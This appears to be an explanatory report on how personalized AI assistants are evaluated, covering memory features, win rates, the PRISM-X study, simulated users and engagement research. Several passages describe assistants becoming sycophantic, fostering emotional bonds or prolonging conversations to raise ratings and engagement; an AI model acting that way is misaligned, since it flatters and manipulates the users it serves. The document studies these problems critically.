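# Measuring whether a personalized assistant helps when its user cannot tell

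## Personalized assistants and how their success is scored

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot or similar program that adapts its behaviour to one person, using what it has stored or inferred about them. Developers and researchers usually score such assistants by whether users prefer the tailored answer, rate it highly or keep coming back. These measures work well for many requests, since a person who wanted a friendlier email can see whether the email is friendlier, but they stop working when the user cannot tell whether the assistant helped.

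Suppose a student has two mathematics tutors on a laptop. One gives the worked answer on request, while the other looks at what the student has tried and offers a hint. The student prefers the tutor that gives answers, finishes the homework sooner with it and rates it five out of five. Three weeks later, in an exam taken without either tutor, the student does worse than a classmate who used the tutor that gives hints. Scoring the two tutors by the student's opinion would have picked the wrong one.

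That student is invented, but research supports the second half of the story fairly well and the first half less well. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found that high-school students used unrestricted GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse on their own. A version with safeguards largely avoided the harm. Whether students want to be given answers is less settled. In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026), 68% of students favoured direct help and 32% favoured indirect support such as hints, while 62% of educators favoured indirect support. But of the 330 students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3.0% wanted a tutor to supply the correct answer, and more than half wrote that an AI tutor should never do so. These results are compatible because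 direct help can stop short of a solution. The programming students most often set the limit at a step-by-step plan. The students in both studies also gave their opinions in advance, and a student an hour from a deadline may choose differently.

### How an assistant adapts to one person

The most familiar method is memory. The program saves details from earlier chats as text, and when the user writes again, it adds whichever details seem relevant to the new message to the model's input. Every user gets the same underlying model with different input. OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024. At first it was a list of notes, which ChatGPT wrote mainly when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, since April 2025 a background process has compiled memories from past conversations, and the 2026 version also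 revises them as time passes, for example by recording that a planned trip has happened. Memories can now also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

Memory is now a standard feature. Anthropic made it available to free users of its chatbot Claude in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists memory as on by default for the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, so many people use a personalized assistant without having decided to.

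Users have seldom chosen what the assistant remembers, either. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their data. They searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store", and found an explicit request behind only 4% of the entries. ChatGPT had created the rest unasked. About 52% of the entries contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. An assistant with this information can adapt to a user's psychology as well as to simple preferences, such as for short answers.

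A profile, which is a short description of the user (occupation, tastes, preferred tone), serves a similar purpose in less text. The developer includes it in the model's input for each conversation. The user may write it, as with ChatGPT's custom instructions, or software may infer it.

Training goes further and changes the model itself. Developers collect a person's ratings or choices and adjust the model to make the kinds of answers that person preferred more likely. Kirk and colleagues tried personalized training with both human and simulated users in *PRISM-X* (2026). Training a separate model for every person is expensive, so other researchers train for tastes that many people share. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), Shen, Xia and colleagues trained small add-on modules for styles such as "warm" and "concise", together with a router that selects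 the modules that seem to suit each request.

To find out whether personalization helps, researchers need to compare the personalized assistant with something else, usually the generic version, which is the same assistant not adapted to the individual.

### The scores

A satisfaction rating is a score that a user gives to an answer, a conversation or a service, often from 1 to 5. Engagement is how much people use a system, which companies measure by clicks, messages, time or return visits. Engagement data are easy to collect because nobody has to answer a question, but they are ambiguous, since a long session may mean that the user was absorbed or stuck. Ratings do not necessarily reflect quality either. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) found that measures of students' engagement were the most robust predictors of whether they rated an AI tutor's feedback as highly helpful, while most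 measures of teaching quality had weak or inconsistent associations with the ratings.

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer one system's answer, usually with ties counted as half. For W wins, T ties and L losses:

win rate = (W + T/2) / (W + T + L)

In a human test, Shen and colleagues compared their trained system with an untrained model that received the style descriptions in its prompt. The trained system won 43 of 96 comparisons, tied 22 and lost 31, a win rate of 56.3% if each tie counts as half a win. With so few comparisons, the sampling error is roughly nine percentage points in either direction, so this result alone cannot rule out that the two systems perform equally well. When a language model judged the same two systems on 499 requests, the trained system's win rate was 61.7%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 65%.

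The 56.3% also reflects only how outside readers judged the answers. Three volunteers read each pair and chose the answer that better fitted a stated preference, such as one for warm and concise replies, while still dealing properly with the request. The researchers had assigned that preference and used a model to reword the request to express it. The volunteers were judging on behalf of somebody else, and nobody asked a user whether the answer had helped.

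To rank many systems from such pairs, researchers often fit the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between two systems' strengths. Software finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable, then ranks the systems by strength. A win rate of 56.3% corresponds to a gap of ln(0.5625/0.4375), or about 0.25. If system A leads B by that much and B leads C by the same, the model predicts that A will beat C about 62% of the time, even if no judge has compared A with C.

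The model is convenient, but it uses one scale for all users, which is a problem for personalization. If half of all users strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the two strengths come out equal, and the ranking hides the differences an assistant would need to adapt to. A ranking also reflects only the question the judges answered, so if they judged style, it ranks the options by style.

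Human judges are slow and expensive, so many studies replace them with simulated users, which are language models prompted to play a person and judge the assistant. Shen and colleagues tested tutors on simulated students, each with a hidden preference for either clear explanations or questions to reason through. They measured satisfaction as the share of a student's replies that raised no objection. Students assigned to prefer explanations were satisfied with 81.9% of turns from an explaining tutor and 62.3% from a questioning one. Students assigned to prefer questions were satisfied with 68.3% of turns from the explaining tutor and 84.1% from the questioning one. These scores largely reflect the preferences the researchers assigned, so they can help check whether a tutor adapts to its student but not whether it teaches. The paper's ethics statement warns against reading the satisfaction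 figures as evidence of human learning.

An outcome measure records what changed for the user, such as a test score or a health result, rather than whether the user liked the assistant. *StudentBench* (2026) uses one for tutoring. Students took a pre-test, spent an hour in their assigned condition and then took a post-test with different questions. The learning gain is the post-test score minus the pre-test score, in percentage points. The tutors received each student's pre-test mistakes but never the post-test, so they could not coach students on its questions.

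### What current benchmarks leave out

Recent benchmarks for personalization mostly score how well an assistant follows a preference or pleases a user. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark with 100 synthetic users and 1,300 preferences in total. A user's preference may appear anywhere in a long chat history, sometimes stated plainly and sometimes only implied by remarks about a bad experience. The model being tested must then answer a question to which the preference is relevant. Another language model scores open-ended answers from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, alignment with it and answer quality. Models did worse as histories grew longer and hints became more indirect. RealPref tests whether an assistant can remember a preference and comply with it, but no real person holds the preference, so complying can never turn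 out to have been a mistake.

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ratings that 90 users had given to 6,474 assistant replies while planning recipes, gifts, trips and how to learn new skills. They gave a language model a summary of how each user had scored replies in other kinds of task, and the model predicted that user's score for a new reply. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.21 for the best judge that had no information about the user. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. The researchers' benchmark, PersTurnBench, ranks models by this predicted satisfaction. They present it as a cheap screening step before human studies, not a replacement for them.

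OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's memory similarly measure how well it recalls facts about the user, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. Preference adherence rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Giving a vegetarian vegetarian recipes counts as a success, and it surely is one for that request.

Most general benchmarks leave out personalization. They put each question to a model with no memory of any user, which Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) call offline evaluation in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste thirteen fixed prompts into their own accounts, and compared the replies with those of the same models offline. The users' accounts gave more varied recommendations on every topic. A request for companies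 produced Tesla 93% of the time offline and 35% of the time in users' accounts. The researchers also simulated ten users and ran 514 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving. A single model's score varied between simulated users by about as much as the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

Memory may not explain the whole gap, because a chat product can also give the model instructions that the offline version lacks. More varied answers are also not necessarily better. Still, the comparison shows that a model's score without memory may not apply to the assistant that a particular person uses.

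### Why a user may be unable to judge

Sometimes users can't tell whether an assistant helped them until later, because at first they can judge only by the task in front of them. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of AI help in learning to write proofs, students with earlier access to the tools scored higher on homework, but scores did not differ significantly on the next exam, which everyone took without AI.

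Other judgements require expertise. The study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo included two college-medicine questions, chosen because the models already gave inconsistent answers to them. For one of these questions, the users' chatbots collectively gave all four possible answers. A user without medical training who received a wrong answer could not have known it was wrong from the answer itself.

The user's experience can also be misleading evidence of whether the assistant helped. Users may think they understand something because the explanation was smooth, or think they are failing because working it out takes effort.

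Lastly, the assistant may change the user's judgement. The clearest case is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users beyond what the facts support. Someone who brings a weak business plan and is told it is strong may leave with a higher opinion of both the plan and the assistant. Training on that person's ratings could make the assistant more sycophantic, since training reinforces whatever earned a high score. A change in the user's judgement would also undermine any method that treats past ratings as a fixed scale, as the score calibration in PersTurnBench does, because a steady rating can hide a decline in quality if months with an assistant have lowered the user's standards.

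Each of these problems needs a different remedy. If the effects are delayed, a researcher can wait and ask the user again, and if the user lacks expertise, the researcher can bring in an expert. A misleading feeling may persist despite the wait and the expert's opinion, so the researcher needs to test what the user can now do. To detect whether the assistant has changed the user's judgement, the researcher needs to compare the user with people who never had the assistant.

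Economists make a related distinction, sorting products by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), separated search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying (such as a dress, for its cut and colour), from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear in use (such as a tin of tuna). Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them, at least without paying for further information. Their example was the removal of an appendix, where the patient knows that the operation took place but cannot tell whether the organ was diseased.

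A single answer from an assistant can have qualities of all these kinds. Its tone and length are visible at a glance. The user finds out whether a recommended restaurant is any good by eating there, but may never find out whether advice about a contract was sound. Reading answers side by side captures the visible qualities best, and research tends to focus on those. Shen and colleagues trained warm, impersonal, concise and thorough styles for single replies. When they drew up these styles, they set aside 198 users who had asked for sources or verification, because a model without tools could not supply those in one reply. A lesson falls in between, because the student may be unable to judge it by feel, but a test taken alone can largely show whether it worked, with modest effort.

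A personalized assistant could be judged by any of four main standards. The user's immediate verdict is the preference, rating or continued use that developers mostly record today. The user's considered verdict is what they think after reflection, with better information or after seeing the results. Decision quality, a standard from medicine, is how well informed a choice is and how well it matches the person's goals. Measured outcomes are changes in the user's life, such as in learning or health, that a researcher can record without asking whether the user liked the assistant.

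## The case for letting users judge for themselves

The simplest of these standards is the user's immediate rating. Developers rely on it largely because it is convenient, but there is also a serious argument for it. People know their own aims and circumstances better than anyone else, and their ratings reflect that knowledge. Anyone who overrules a rating either knows less about the person or has other interests. The rating is therefore the best available evidence of whether the assistant helped.

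The conclusion follows only if every step holds for the task. The steps all hold fairly well for tone, format and taste, but at least one is doubtful for much else that people now ask of assistants.

### What people know about themselves

The classic argument that people know themselves best comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary man or woman has far better means of knowing their own "feelings and circumstances" than anyone else. An assistant helping someone write to an estranged brother has only what the user has typed, but the user knows what the quarrel was about, how the brother takes a joke, and whether the aim is to make peace or merely to be polite.

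People also want different things from the same assistant. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) recruited 107 people to solve mathematics problems or write documents with the help of nine language models. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same model. Their ratings of the conversation differed in 85% of these pairs, and by more than one point out of ten in 56%. Some of this is noise, and the conversations also went differently, but it seems unlikely that one fixed idea of a good tutor could have suited them all.

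In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill held that on wants and tastes there is "no appeal from the person who feels them", and he also trusted people to judge the tools of their daily work. He made exceptions for education, because "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation", and for decisions that bind a person far into the future. He wrote that confidence in people's own judgement is justified only where that judgement rests on actual experience, especially present experience.

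These limits also apply to assistants. If a user asks for a warmer tone, a shorter answer or a funnier birthday message, pleasing the user is most of the task, so the user's verdict is close to final. A programmer can often judge a few lines of code in a language they use every day. But a student learning algebra lacks the knowledge that the lesson should supply, and a person deciding whether to lock up their savings for thirty years has not lived through the result. Both may know exactly what they want but be unable to tell whether the assistant's answer will get it for them.

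### A test with the people the models had learned from

Even when people know what suits them, their ratings have to reflect it. The strongest test of personalization by this standard is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which asked people to judge models that had learned from their own earlier ratings. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had described how they wanted an AI to behave and rated answers from 21 language models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which.

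All four models came from Llama 3.1, a family of models whose weights Meta has made public. They differed in what they had learned about people:

- The base model was the 8-billion-parameter version as Meta released it, with no data from the participants.
- The pooled model had further training on the preferences of all the participants together, and treated every user alike.
- The individual model had training on the same preferences, but it also learned a separate code for each person.
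- The profile model had no further training. It received a description of the participant in its prompt, much as a chatbot with memory does. Some participants' descriptions contained only facts such as age, gender and employment. Others' also contained a summary that GPT-4o had written from their earlier conversations and ratings. Some participants got the 8-billion-parameter version and others a larger one with 70 billion.

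The pooled and individual models learned through direct preference optimization, a training method that builds on the Bradley-Terry model. The method defines the strength of an answer y to a prompt x as

θ(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave to it, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the original. Training adjusts the model until the answers people preferred tend to have greater strength than the ones they rejected.

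For the individual model, the probability also depends on the user. The software puts ten artificial tokens that encode the user's tastes before the prompt. Each user's tokens are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so the software can describe a new taste without learning everything from scratch. Part of the training replaces the real user with a generic one, which teaches the model what most people like.

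Each participant completed four rounds of conversation, covering a subject of their choice, something that reflected their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The training data had not covered the last topic. In each round they typed one opening message, saw four replies, and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

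| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | (reference) |
| Profile | 17.7% | −3.61 |

If participants had chosen at random, each of the four models would have received 25% of first choices. The shares imply that the individual model would beat the base model in about 59% of direct comparisons, a clear but modest lead. Participants also said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the individual model than for the base model, though they did not actually pay anything.

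Personalization accounted for much less than the full lead. The pooled model is the fair comparison because it learned from the same data but did not adapt to individuals. The individual model scored only 1.46 points out of 100 higher, and would win about 53% of direct comparisons by the same calculation as before. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the difference between these two was no longer statistically significant.

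Even the 1.46-point gap may be too high. The pooled model had more technical failures, and a failure on the first reply lowered a model's score by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for failures statistically, but when they instead removed the affected data, the gap shrank to between 0.4 and 0.9 points, depending on how much they removed. Most of the improvement seems to have come from training on a varied group of people, with little added by tailoring the model to each one. The pooled model may have had an advantage with people who returned to their old topics, because it had already been trained on what people like them wanted to hear about those topics.

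The profile model's poor results are weaker evidence against commercial chatbots than they seem. The researchers tested it on small models with simple prompts, and they expect the method to work better with leading models. The profile model also gave the shortest answers, and length turned out to matter a great deal.

### What the participants rewarded

First replies averaged 306 characters from the base model, about 355 from the pooled and individual models, and 262 from the profile model. The odds that a participant would choose a reply were 1.57 times as high for each additional 100 characters. At that rate, 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%, which is most of the pooled model's 31% advantage over the base model and about half of the individual model's 46%. When the researchers controlled for length, the individual model kept a significant advantage over the base model,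 while the pooled model's advantage shrank much more. Length also explained most of the profile model's deficit.

The ratings don't distinguish a reasonable preference for longer answers, which can contain more useful information, from a habit of mistaking length for substance.

Style mattered too. The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4, score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. They then estimated how much each trait predicted a participant's rating when the other traits and the length stayed the same. The two models with preference training scored higher than the other two on these traits:

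| Trait | Increase with preference training | Rating points per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete, tailored content) | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting as a friend, fostering an emotional bond) | +0.63 | 1.11 |

The fourth trait, opinionatedness, fell slightly and did not predict ratings.

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how many rating points went with each change. The increase in specificity corresponds to about 2.2 points, sycophancy to 1.1 and relationship-seeking to 0.7, out of a gap of roughly seven points between the models with preference training and those without. These are correlations, so they may not reflect what would happen if a developer changed one trait alone. But they suggest that participants mostly rewarded specificity, which they had good reason to want, and rewarded sycophancy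 and relationship-seeking less.

Whether that undermines the ratings depends on why people gave them. Some people want encouragement and know that they are getting it, so their ratings express a taste, which Mill would treat as final. Others rate the assistant higher because they mistake its agreement for a sign that they are right. Both might enter 80 on the same scale, and the ratings would not show the difference.

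Ratings are also an imperfect record of what a person likes. Participants' highest-rated model matched the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of rounds, although they gave both verdicts in the same sitting. The model they spoke to first or wrote most to was the one they explicitly preferred even less often, in only about 30% to 39% of cases. Their general wishes were steadier. When shown the instructions they had written for an ideal AI two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences, though nearly half made some edits when invited to.

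The participants were no better at recognizing personalization. When the researchers asked which model felt most personalized, the answers followed the same order as the preferences. Participants placed the profile model last, below the base model, even though the profile model had a description of them and the base model had no information about them. In 79% of rounds, the reply that felt most personalized was also the favourite. People may feel understood by an assistant partly because they like what it wrote.

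PRISM-X is therefore good evidence of who prefers what, at least over a few minutes. The participants were the right people to ask, they did not know which model was which, and they judged conversations on topics they had chosen. But PRISM-X did not measure whether discussing stress left participants less stressed a week later, or whether discussing a controversy left them better informed. Kirk and colleagues say their experiment does not address these longer-term effects, and warn that training on short-term preferences may work against them.

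### Simulated users as stand-ins

If people know themselves best, a language model playing a person should be a poor substitute. Kirk and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant, given that person's demographic details, stated values and wishes for an ideal AI. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

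The simulated users reproduced the overall result almost perfectly. Model strengths estimated from their rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher with those estimated from human rankings. But they were poor at predicting individuals. The simulated user picked the participant's favourite model in 40.1% of rounds when it read the real conversations and in 32.3% when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for people's own consistency. Because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, simulated users can be adequate for choosing one model for everybody but of little use for deciding what suits one person.

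Some of the simulated users' errors had nothing to do with the models' answers. When simulated users held their own conversations, they chose the model in the first position as best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. Real people showed only a slight preference for the last position. Simulated users also stuck to safe subjects such as remote work, while real people raised abortion, immigration and recent news.

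Simulated users may also hide the problem that ratings create. In conversations with human users, sycophancy from either the user or the model predicted slightly more sycophancy from the other in the next turn. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. A developer who tested only on simulated users could miss the escalation.

Simulated ratings matched human ratings more closely when Dou and colleagues added details to the simulations about how each person wrote and what they knew or wanted. The correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. But they calculated these figures over 27 groups of conversations, which smooths out individual differences. They also took each person's details from the real conversation that the simulation was supposed to match, and a developer testing a new assistant would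 have no such conversation.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) describes more encouraging work with "digital twins", which are simulations of a particular person built from long interviews or surveys. The twins matched people's survey answers about 86% to 88% as often as people repeated their own answers. In PRISM-X, the better simulation reached only about 58% of people's own consistency. The tasks are too different to compare these results directly, since a survey answer is often a settled opinion, unlike a verdict on a new conversation. One set of twins also reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

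The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a shop's customer-service tasks, with either real people or language models as the customers. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations were least faithful for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so relying on them could favour assistants that suit some groups better than others.

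Simulation can still be a useful place to start. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, used simulated people to train an assistant that offers help unprompted. Their final check again relied on ratings, given by 34 real people who reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted to them.

### Whether anyone else knows better

Mill also gave reasons to distrust anyone who would overrule a person about their own life. Other people's interest in that life is usually "trifling" compared with the person's own, and they must rely on "general presumptions", which may be wrong, either in general or in the particular case.

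Outside judges of personalized answers seem to have this problem. In a small test in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed on the better answer 94% of the time for ordinary prompts and 40% of the time for prompts tailored to a particular user. The second figure has a margin of 43 points either way, so it is only suggestive. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected more judgements in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. Their three raters found 54.6% of personalized answers no better than generic ones, while language models acting as judges rated personalization more highly than the raters did. The best model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37. But the raters' own ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33, and none of the raters was the person the answers were for. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this person should ideally be the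 judge.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a personalized "deep research" tool and asked its users to judge it. The tool searches scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. It infers a researcher's profile from papers they select, proposes ways to tailor its answer to their question, and writes the report once they have approved or changed the proposals.

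A language model that saw a synthetic user's profile preferred the tool's personalized proposals to generic ones more than 91% of the time. In a pilot study, five real people liked both kinds of proposal about equally often, around 60% of the time, but all five preferred the finished personalized reports to generic ones.

The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the tool. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed. For instance, profiles exaggerated a person's expertise, proposals narrowed the question too much, and reports were too vague to be informative.

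To see whether better automatic tests could have caught these errors, Balepur and colleagues asked four language models to predict which outputs the participants had disliked. The models saw the same papers and context as the participants, and were given examples and a definition of each kind of error. For every disliked output, the test included two that the same person had liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would have been right two thirds of the time. None of the four models did significantly better than this. The test was deliberately hard, because one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one in style. A model trained on many more examples might do better.

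This evidence supports trusting users about what they like. It leaves open whether other people can tell what helps, because every one of these judges had to guess or stand in for somebody's preference, and the user has an obvious advantage at that. A lawyer can check an assistant's advice on a contract without guessing whether the client enjoyed reading it. The scientists in the study were experts in their fields and could spot a vague report, but even they had to predict how useful a report would be. One expected the tool to save time "on the order of days", but the study did not follow them long enough to find out whether it did.

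Mill's suspicion of other people's interests is partly justified here, since a company that overrules its users may do so for profit. But a company that relies on users' ratings still decides which ratings to collect and what to do with them, and it has reason to favour whatever sells subscriptions. An examiner or a doctor with nothing to sell may have fewer competing interests than the company.

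Mill's conclusion is also too narrow to support the argument for ratings. *On Liberty* opposes forcing adults to act for their own good, but it explicitly allows others to offer them advice and even press it on them, as long as the person remains "the final judge". Giving students a test, or telling users that an assistant they like has been making them worse at their work, doesn't force anyone to do anything. Objections to deciding for other people start to apply when a developer uses such results to change the assistant against its users' wishes.

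### Cheap, fast and available for everything

Ratings are also cheaper and faster to collect than the alternatives. Kirk and colleagues collected more than 67,000 preference judgements for about £5,500, or roughly 8 pence each, by paying participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes. A company with millions of users can collect ratings for almost nothing and see the effect of a change within days. A study of learning, by contrast, needs tests, a comparison group and enough time for people to learn.

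Ratings also work for requests that have no other measure, such as writing a wedding speech or planning a holiday itinerary. Developers cannot wait for another measure to be developed before deciding which version of an assistant to release.

Cost is a weaker reason to trust ratings where the user cannot judge, and alone it would not even favour asking real users. In experiments by Dou and colleagues, a conversation with a person cost $5.33 for mathematics tutoring and $6.50 for writing a document, while a simulated one cost about 10 cents. Many researchers have used simulations or avoided real users in some other way. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of the 31 personalization papers they examined from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology, included studies with real end users.

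## The case for users' considered judgement over their clicks

People often regret a choice soon after making it, and a score recorded at the moment of choice can't capture that regret. Those who favour considered judgement agree with Mill that users should judge for themselves, but they would wait until users are better informed. If someone talks to an assistant until two in the morning, a measure based on minutes of use counts the session as a success. If that person wishes the next day that they had gone to bed, the session was a failure by their own considered judgement.

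### Why use may not show what people want

Economists use the term revealed preference for the opposing assumption, that what people choose shows what they want. A company relies on it whenever it treats a click or a long session as a sign that the user is better off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the assumption can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' good. They compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of food and refills it. Refilling would be fine if the bowl held salad, but if it held potato chips, the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

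In their model, a user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos, with two selves sharing control. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it knows how the impulsive self will behave. Four quantities determine what happens:

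- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the person could be doing instead, for the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested and gains v − W per item on average. This phase always includes a first item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. Its expected length is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items, so its expected value is (v − W)/(1 − q).

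In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough and gains nothing more from the content, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This phase lasts for at least one item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, for an expected length of p/(1 − p). Each of these items costs the user W. Adding the phases gives

expected utility = max[(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), 0]

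expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility cannot fall below zero, because a user whose reflective self expects a loss does not open the app. Utility and session length are then both zero.

Suppose that W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5. The user spends five items on average in the worthwhile phase and gains 2.5, then overruns by one item and loses 1. The company now tries some changes:

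| Version | q | p | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.33 | 0.17 |
| Interesting for longer | 16/19 (about 0.84) | 0.5 | 7.33 | 2.17 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions lengthen the session by the same amount, but one removes most of the benefit and the other raises it by 44%. Even a well-intentioned company could not tell them apart from session length alone.

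The company would also get little warning before users left. As p rises, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.71, where the average session is 7.5 items and the user gains nothing. Beyond that point, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only p, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

Maximizing engagement serves users nearly as well as possible when none of the content strongly tempts them to keep going and all of it is about equally valuable. But it can fail even without temptation. Someone who wants to pair earphones with a phone is best served by one clear video, though a string of poor ones would keep them watching longer. Similarly, an assistant that takes six messages to settle a question it could have settled in one serves its user worse but scores higher if engagement is measured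 by the number of messages.

### Evidence from social media

Many people choose to limit their own phone use when given the means, which suggests that their use does not always reflect what they want. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits on their apps. In most cases they could not override a limit on the spot, and any change took effect only the next day. Without being paid to do so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature. Having the feature reduced use of six tempting apps, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

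Counting return visits instead of minutes may not show a company what users think on reflection, because some return visits are probably habit. In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. If using an app less makes people want it less later, then using it more probably makes them want it more.

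The researchers used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. The figure depends on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, and the participants were volunteers during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. The researchers also used the surveys to guide participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, which probably increased the effect. Even if the estimate is right, people would keep more than two thirds of their use if they had full control over it.

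In another experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users reported greater well-being. After the experiment, they also used Facebook much less and valued it less, which suggests that some people overvalue a service until they have tried living without it. But they also knew less about the news, a loss that people may not notice when judging whether the break was good for them.

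The effect on well-being looks small in a much larger study that academics ran with Facebook's owner, Meta, before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, psychological interventions improve emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. Participants spent most of the time they saved on other apps, so the study mainly compared Facebook and Instagram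 with those apps.

These experiments concern how much people use a platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied what a platform shows them. For each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have displayed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

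Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. But the participants rated the ranking's selections only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and rated its political selections 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it selected also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger.

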